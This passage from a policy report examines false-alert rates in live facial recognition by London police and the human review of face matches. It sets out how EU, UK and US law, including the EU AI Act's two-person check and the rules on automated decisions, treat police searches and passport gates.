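If 2.1% of alerts had still been false in late 2024, nine or ten of the 453 would have been false. Chance is very unlikely to explain a fall to zero, and the higher threshold is the obvious explanation. The force's commissioner, Mark Rowley, said that more than three million faces passed the cameras in 2025, with 12 false alerts, according to Eastern Eye's *London police win court battle over live facial recognition*. That is at most about one false alert per 250,000 faces.

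Even the false match rate for early 2024 was lower than the laboratory had predicted. The force's watchlists held roughly 10,000 to 17,000 names, so at a threshold of 0.60 the test results suggested at least one false match per 6,000 people. The recorded rate was less than a fifth of that. The laboratory based its estimate on only twelve false matches, so chance may account for some of the gap. The force may also have missed some false alerts, for example when officers lost the person in the crowd before identifying them.

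Officers approached the person flagged in eight of the 12 false alerts in 2025 and had no contact in the other four. Reviewers therefore stopped at most a third of the mistakes, compared with just over half in the older London trial, but 12 alerts are too few to show that reviewers have become worse.

The Russian figures are much harder to assess. The police spokeswoman in St Petersburg said the system had never made a mistake before. She did not say how many faces had been scanned or how many alerts had been checked, and her claim could cover only mistakes that the police had recognised.

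Rowley also said that none of the 12 false alerts led to an arrest. That would also be true of Thompson's alert, because officers detained him and threatened to arrest him but did not do so. To show how false alerts affect people, the force would have to publish how many people it stopped, for how long, and what convinced officers to let them go.

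## Laws on human review and automated decisions

British police rules require an officer to assess a face match before anyone approaches the traveller. Several European and British laws also require a person to take part in such decisions, but none sets a minimum time for the review. Whether a few seconds would be enough depends on what the reviewer can do in that time and what happens to the traveller afterwards.

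### Live searches under the EU AI Act

The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) applies in EU countries but not in Britain. Article 5 bans police from using real-time remote biometric identification, such as a live watchlist search on a station concourse, in public places except for a few purposes.

The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red lines under the EU AI Act* points out that the ban covers a system only if it identifies people remotely, works in real time, operates in a publicly accessible place and serves law enforcement. A station counts as publicly accessible even if people need a ticket to enter. The Act's preamble excludes border control areas from publicly accessible places, so the same camera could be banned in an airport's check-in hall but not at passport control.

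Police may still run a live search if it is strictly necessary for one of these purposes:

- finding particular victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, or missing people
- preventing a specific and imminent threat to life or safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack
- finding someone suspected of a serious crime on the Act's list, such as murder, rape or armed robbery, if the maximum sentence is at least four years.

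Much of the watchlist in the London stations would not fit any of the three purposes. Football supporters under travel bans and people on bail, for example, would qualify only if the police also suspected them of a listed crime.

The exceptions also apply only in countries that have passed a law allowing police to use them. The police must then assess the effect on fundamental rights and obtain approval for each use from a court or an independent authority whose decision is binding. *Prohibited AI Practices* explains that in an urgent case they can start without approval but must request it within 24 hours. If the court or authority refuses, the police must stop at once and delete the data and results. In the British trial, by contrast, a senior officer from the same police force gives the approval.

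Searches of recorded video come under looser rules than real-time searches. Verfassungsblog's *AI Act and the Prohibition of Real-Time Biometric Identification* (2024) examines this distinction. Police can't avoid the ban by waiting a minute before they search, because the Act's definition of "real-time" includes short delays.

Even if a live search has been approved, Article 5 forbids decisions that have an adverse legal effect on someone and are "based solely on the output" of the system, according to the text reproduced by the compliance firm Prighter. If an officer compares the pictures for five seconds and then makes an arrest on other grounds as well, the decision does not rest solely on the output. The rule would be a greater obstacle to a barrier that automatically held a passenger for the police, since it would restrict the passenger's liberty before anyone had checked the match.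 It is less clear that sending the passenger to a desk would have an adverse legal effect.

### Two people, from December 2027

Article 14 of the Act sets out fuller rules on human review for "high-risk" systems, which include remote face identification. The people overseeing such a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its results, reject or reverse them, and stop it. The system's design must also help them stay aware of automation bias. Awareness alone is a weak remedy, since students whom Fysh and Bindemann warned about errors in the labels still followed many of the wrong labels.

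Article 14 prohibits any "action or decision" based on a remote identification match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. "Action" is broad enough to include sending an officer across a concourse.

A second reviewer would prevent many mistaken stops. In the earlier example of 300,000 passengers, the software produced an average of 2.7 correct alerts and 5 false ones. Suppose each reviewer accepts 72% of correct matches and 25% of false ones, the rates that Howard and colleagues measured when people saw the label "same person". If the reviewers judge independently, both accept 52% of the correct alerts and 6% of the false ones. Staff would approach an average of 0.3 wrong people instead of 1.25 with one reviewer, but only 1.4 listed people instead of 1.9. The real gain would be smaller, because a close lookalike could mislead both reviewers.

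The second check also makes it harder to finish in time. With a 30-second window and reviews that average 20 seconds, a single reviewer with no queue finishes 78% of reviews in time. Two people reviewing at the same time would both finish in time for about 60% of alerts. If the second began only after the first had finished, they would both finish in time for 44%.

The Act's preamble states that the two checks should not cause unnecessary delay and that it may be enough for the system to log them automatically. Two trained people could therefore meet the requirement by each looking at the match for a few seconds. Article 12 requires the log to identify the people who confirmed the match, but not to show how long each of them looked.

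EU or national law can exempt police and border authorities from the two-person check where the requirement is considered disproportionate. The other oversight duties would still apply.

These duties are not yet in force. Most of the Act was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, according to *AI Regulation published in the EU official journal* (2024) by KAN, a German body that works on safety standards. This summer, the Council of the European Union (2026) and the European Parliament adopted an amending law that postponed the duties for systems like these to December 2027. Older systems have even longer under the original Act.

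| Rule | When it applies |
|---|---|
| Ban on live police searches, with its exceptions and approval procedure | Since 2 February 2025 |
| Bar on adverse legal decisions based solely on a live match | Since 2 February 2025 |
| Human oversight and the two-person check | From 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk duties for older systems that public authorities use | By 2 August 2030 |
| High-risk duties for older parts of the EU's large border databases, including the Entry/Exit System | By 31 December 2030 |

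An EU country that allows live face recognition searches in its stations must have a court or independent authority approve them, but it does not yet have to provide two reviewers.

### Why passport gates get different treatment

The Act treats one-to-one verification much more leniently. A system whose only purpose is to confirm that people are who they claim to be does not count as remote identification, so neither the ban nor the two-person check applies to it. The Act's high-risk list for border control also leaves out systems that verify travel documents. A gate that compares a traveller with the photograph in their passport can therefore open or stay shut without anyone confirming the result.

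This is reasonable for a traveller who presents a passport and can go to an officer if the comparison fails. It is harder to apply to gates that search a database, such as those Border Force may have tested at Manchester. These gates might not count as "remote" identification, because the traveller takes an active part by stopping and looking into a camera. But without a passport there is no travel document to verify. An EU version would probably be high-risk under the border control heading, and would need human oversight but not two people to confirm each match.

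### What counts as an automated decision

EU data protection law already applies to all these systems. Border checks on travellers usually come under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, while police searches for suspects usually come under the Law Enforcement Directive, which each country turns into national law.

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Article 11 of the Directive prohibits solely automated decisions that have an adverse legal effect on a person or significantly affect them. Under both laws, a country can authorise such decisions by law if it provides safeguards, including the right to have a person intervene. Both laws add further conditions for decisions that rely on face data used for identification,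 because this data is especially sensitive.

An organisation can't escape these rules by having an employee press "approve" every time. European data protection authorities said in joint guidelines in 2018 that human involvement must be meaningful. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. An operator may meet that standard in a few seconds if they look at both pictures, know how the software fails and can reject the alert, but not if they only have time to read the word "match".

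In a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German company that calculates credit scores, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a score could itself be an automated decision if a lender drew strongly on it when deciding whether to give someone a contract. By the same reasoning, a face recognition alert could count as the decision if officers nearly always acted on it. There are good arguments against this, since an officer who talks to a passenger has more evidence than the alert, and the court was not considering face recognition.

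The court examined human review at airports more directly in 2022, in *Ligue des droits humains*, a case about automatic searches of airline passenger records. EU law requires a person to check each match from those searches. The court noted that in 2018 and 2019 reviewers had found that at least five of every six people flagged were wrong matches. It held that countries must give reviewers clear and objective criteria. The searches use booking details, not faces, so their error rate doesn't apply to face recognition. The ruling is still good evidence that EU judges expect reviewers to do more than quickly confirm a match.

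### Is a referral a significant decision?

When a passport gate stays shut and sends a traveller to an officer, no human has taken part in that step. The remaining issue under data protection law is whether the effect is serious enough. The 2018 guidelines look for a strong effect on someone's circumstances or choices, a lasting impact, or exclusion or discrimination. They give refusal of admission to a country as an example of a legal effect. No court has drawn the line for referrals, but the likely answers are:

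| What happens | Legal or similarly significant effect? |
|---|---|
| The traveller waits two minutes for an officer | Probably not |
| The traveller misses a flight because no officer is free | Possibly |
| The gate refers the same person on nearly every trip | Possibly, taken together |
| A barrier holds a passenger until police arrive | Probably |
| An officer refuses entry or makes an arrest | Yes |

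At an ordinary passport gate, probably neither step meets both parts of the test. The referral to an officer is fully automatic but probably not significant, while any refusal of entry that follows, which is significant, involves the officer. This depends on staffing, because if a border post has no officer at the desk for two hours, the referral starts to look like an automated refusal of entry.

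### The Schengen rules for gates

The Schengen Borders Code, the EU's rulebook for its external borders, allows countries to use self-service kiosks and automatic gates. A border guard must supervise them and watch for improper or fraudulent use. The system must send travellers to a guard if their identity is in doubt or they don't meet an entry condition. The supervising guard can also send travellers to a guard for other reasons.

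The Code requires guards to supervise the machines but not to review each match. A gate can open for a traveller without a guard spending any time on them, and the Code sets no limit on how many gates one guard may watch.

The Code gives travellers much more protection against being refused entry than against being kept waiting. Under Article 14 of the Code (not of the AI Act), only an authority with the legal power to refuse entry can do so. The authority must give precise reasons on a standard form, and the traveller can appeal. A few seconds would not be enough to identify which entry condition the traveller does not meet and complete the form.

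### British law since February 2026

Britain kept its own version of the GDPR when it left the EU, and the Data Protection Act 2018 sets separate rules for the police. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 changed both sets of rules, and its changes on automated decisions took effect in February 2026.

The 2025 Act relaxed the rules for most automated decisions but kept a stricter one for sensitive data, including biometric data that identifies someone. Under the Act, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. For police, a decision is significant if it has an adverse legal effect or a similarly significant adverse effect. Police can take a solely automated significant decision using sensitive data only if the traveller explicitly consents or the law requires or authorises it.

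British Transport Police's present system should comply with these laws, as long as operators and officers actually assess each alert. A barrier that locked automatically on a watchlist match would be much harder to justify, because passengers haven't consented and no British statute specifically allows the police to hold someone that way.

When police make a solely automated decision, they must normally tell the person and offer a way to challenge it and get human intervention. They can skip these steps for reasons such as preventing crime, but a person must then reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable, which may be too late for a passenger to catch their train.

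Parliament left "meaningful" undefined. Ministers can make regulations that specify when human involvement is or isn't meaningful, so they could set requirements for live face matches. Without such regulations, a force would have to argue that its operators' involvement is meaningful based on what they do, and logs of their review times would be useful evidence.

The UK GDPR also requires legal authority and a substantial public interest if a passport gate uses biometric data to make a decision without human involvement or the traveller's consent. Immigration rules from 2010 authorise gates to admit eligible visitors. The Immigration Act 1971 gives immigration officers the power to refuse entry.

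### The government's plan for a new law

In December 2025, the UK government asked for views on a dedicated law. In its *Consultation on a new legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2025), the Home Office promised to respond within 12 weeks of the consultation, which closed on 12 February 2026. It published its response on 4 November, almost nine months later.

In July, a House of Lords committee asked the Home Secretary, Shabana Mahmood, why legislation on facial recognition was taking so long, according to Biometric Update's *UK Home Secretary pressed over delays to facial recognition legislation* (2026). The committee's chair also asked why she had allowed police to move from mobile to fixed cameras in the meantime. Mahmood replied that a legal basis already existed, but that forces needed a stronger framework to apply the technology consistently.

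The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics, facial recognition* (2026) commits the government to specific legal powers and duties for police and other public bodies, and to an independent oversight body that would take over the work of existing ones. The department's accompanying announcement, *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), adds independent testing for bias and a legal code of practice. If a force persistently broke the rules, the new body could seek a court injunction to stop it using the technology.

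The law would also restrict live searches to places where officers believe wanted people could be present. A wanted person could almost always be present at a busy London station. British Transport Police already apply a similar test to their watchlists, so the new test might change little unless Parliament requires specific evidence.

The new duties in the announcement do not include human review. It is mentioned only in a comment from Neil Basu, a former head of counter-terrorism policing, who supports the technology "with a real police officer making the final decision". The code could still require human review and specify what a reviewer must do before an officer approaches anyone.

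Big Brother Watch objects that codes of practice "offer little legal accountability if breached". The existing code for surveillance cameras partly supports this objection, because breaching it does not by itself make an authority liable, though a court can take the breach into account. The proposed power to seek injunctions would be stronger, but it would do little for a passenger who has already missed a train because of a false match.

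Campaigners disagree about whether Britain should copy the EU's AI Act. Liberty's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics, facial recognition* (2026) favours a model inspired by the Act. Statewatch's *Submission to Home Office consultation on a new legal framework* warns against copying it, arguing that its safeguards are vague or easy to get round. Both positions have merit. The Act's requirement for outside approval would be a real change for British police, but its two-person check has an exemption for the authorities that run most of these systems.

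The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, wants the new rules to build on existing law. According to Biometric Update's *UK data watchdog responds to govt consultation*, the ICO is concerned that a new regulator could make decisions that conflict with those of existing regulators. For example, the new regulator and the ICO could disagree about whether a five-second human review was meaningful.

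William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, welcomed the plan. But his *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (17 November 2026) lists what is missing, including how necessity and proportionality will be measured and what "meaningful oversight" will involve in practice. The statement also shows that the government had not yet introduced the Police Reform Bill, which is to contain the new rules, to Parliament. On 25 November, the Home Affairs Committee announced an inquiry into police technology, including live face recognition (*New inquiry*, 2026).

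The proposed facial recognition rules would cover England and Wales, according to EconoTimes' *UK Commissioner Backs Facial Recognition Rules, Seeks Oversight Details* (2026). British Transport Police also work in Scotland, so the force could have different duties at Euston and Glasgow Central.

### The United States

US federal law has no general equivalent of Article 22. The Constitution requires police to justify an arrest with probable cause, but it does not give travellers the right to have a person review a face match before a gate redirects them. The rule on photographing foreign travellers provides for a manual document check when a match fails, but that procedure applies to only one programme.

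The closest federal statute is a 1988 amendment to the Privacy Act that covers government benefits. An agency that finds a discrepancy by comparing computer records must generally verify it independently, and let the person contest it, before cutting off payments. The amendment does not cover face recognition searches of travellers.

Under an April 2025 White House memorandum, federal agencies must provide human oversight for "high-impact" AI. The memorandum is an instruction to the executive branch, not a statute, and agencies can waive the requirement in particular cases.

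Washington State has come closer to the European approach. Its 2020 law on face recognition requires meaningful human review of state and local agencies' decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects. The reviewer must have training and the authority to change the decision. However, the law exempts identity checks that an agency carries out on airport travellers with the federal government.

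### Does mandatory review protect travellers or shift the blame?

Ben Green criticizes these requirements in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), which examines 41 policies. He argues that people are mostly unable to do the job the policies give them, because they follow bad advice from algorithms, reject good advice and can't reliably tell the difference. He also argues that promising human review makes it easier for governments to adopt flawed algorithms, because officials can point to the reviewer as the safeguard.

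A reviewer who then misses an error may be blamed for it. Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone" in a 2019 paper of that name. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In her comparison, the person nearest to an automated system takes the blame, which protects the organisation and the technology.

The experiments on face matching only partly support Green's first argument, because even a poor reviewer prevents some mistaken stops. Green wants agencies to justify using an algorithm at all and to provide evidence that people can oversee it as planned. The public or its representatives would then decide whether to allow it. Green does not propose keeping the cameras without the review.

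His second argument is harder to answer. A court that gives weight to human review should consider how often it works. The High Court relied partly on officers' assessments when it upheld the Metropolitan Police's policy, yet reviewers had stopped at most four of the force's 12 false alerts in 2025.

Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price offer a partial reply in *Humans in the Loop* (2023). They agree that adding a person often fails to improve accuracy, but point out that people can serve other purposes, such as explaining a decision, taking responsibility for it or treating someone with dignity. They want laws to specify the person's role and design the job around it. A traveller at a referral desk may need an officer mainly to listen and look at other documents, so the officer's skill at comparing faces matters less. Accuracy matters much more for the operator who screens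 watchlist alerts, because that operator has no contact with the passenger.

Johann Laux (2023) accepts that human reviewers may be incompetent or have poor incentives, but concludes that institutions should check the reviewers rather than abandon review. His *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* proposes ways to do this under the AI Act. On a concourse, this could include sending reviewers test alerts and letting an outside body inspect the results.

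This is close to Green's remedy, so they disagree more about how much evidence an authority needs before it relies on reviewers than about what reviewers can do. Green would require that evidence in advance, and test alerts could provide some of it before a station switches on its cameras. Neither the EU nor the British laws on automated decisions set a minimum share of false matches that reviewers must catch.

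Evidence of that kind would also make it easier to assign blame fairly. If operators reject most false test alerts when they have 20 seconds but few when they have five, the force is responsible for choosing the shorter time. An operator who has plenty of time and approves an obviously wrong match should still have to explain why.
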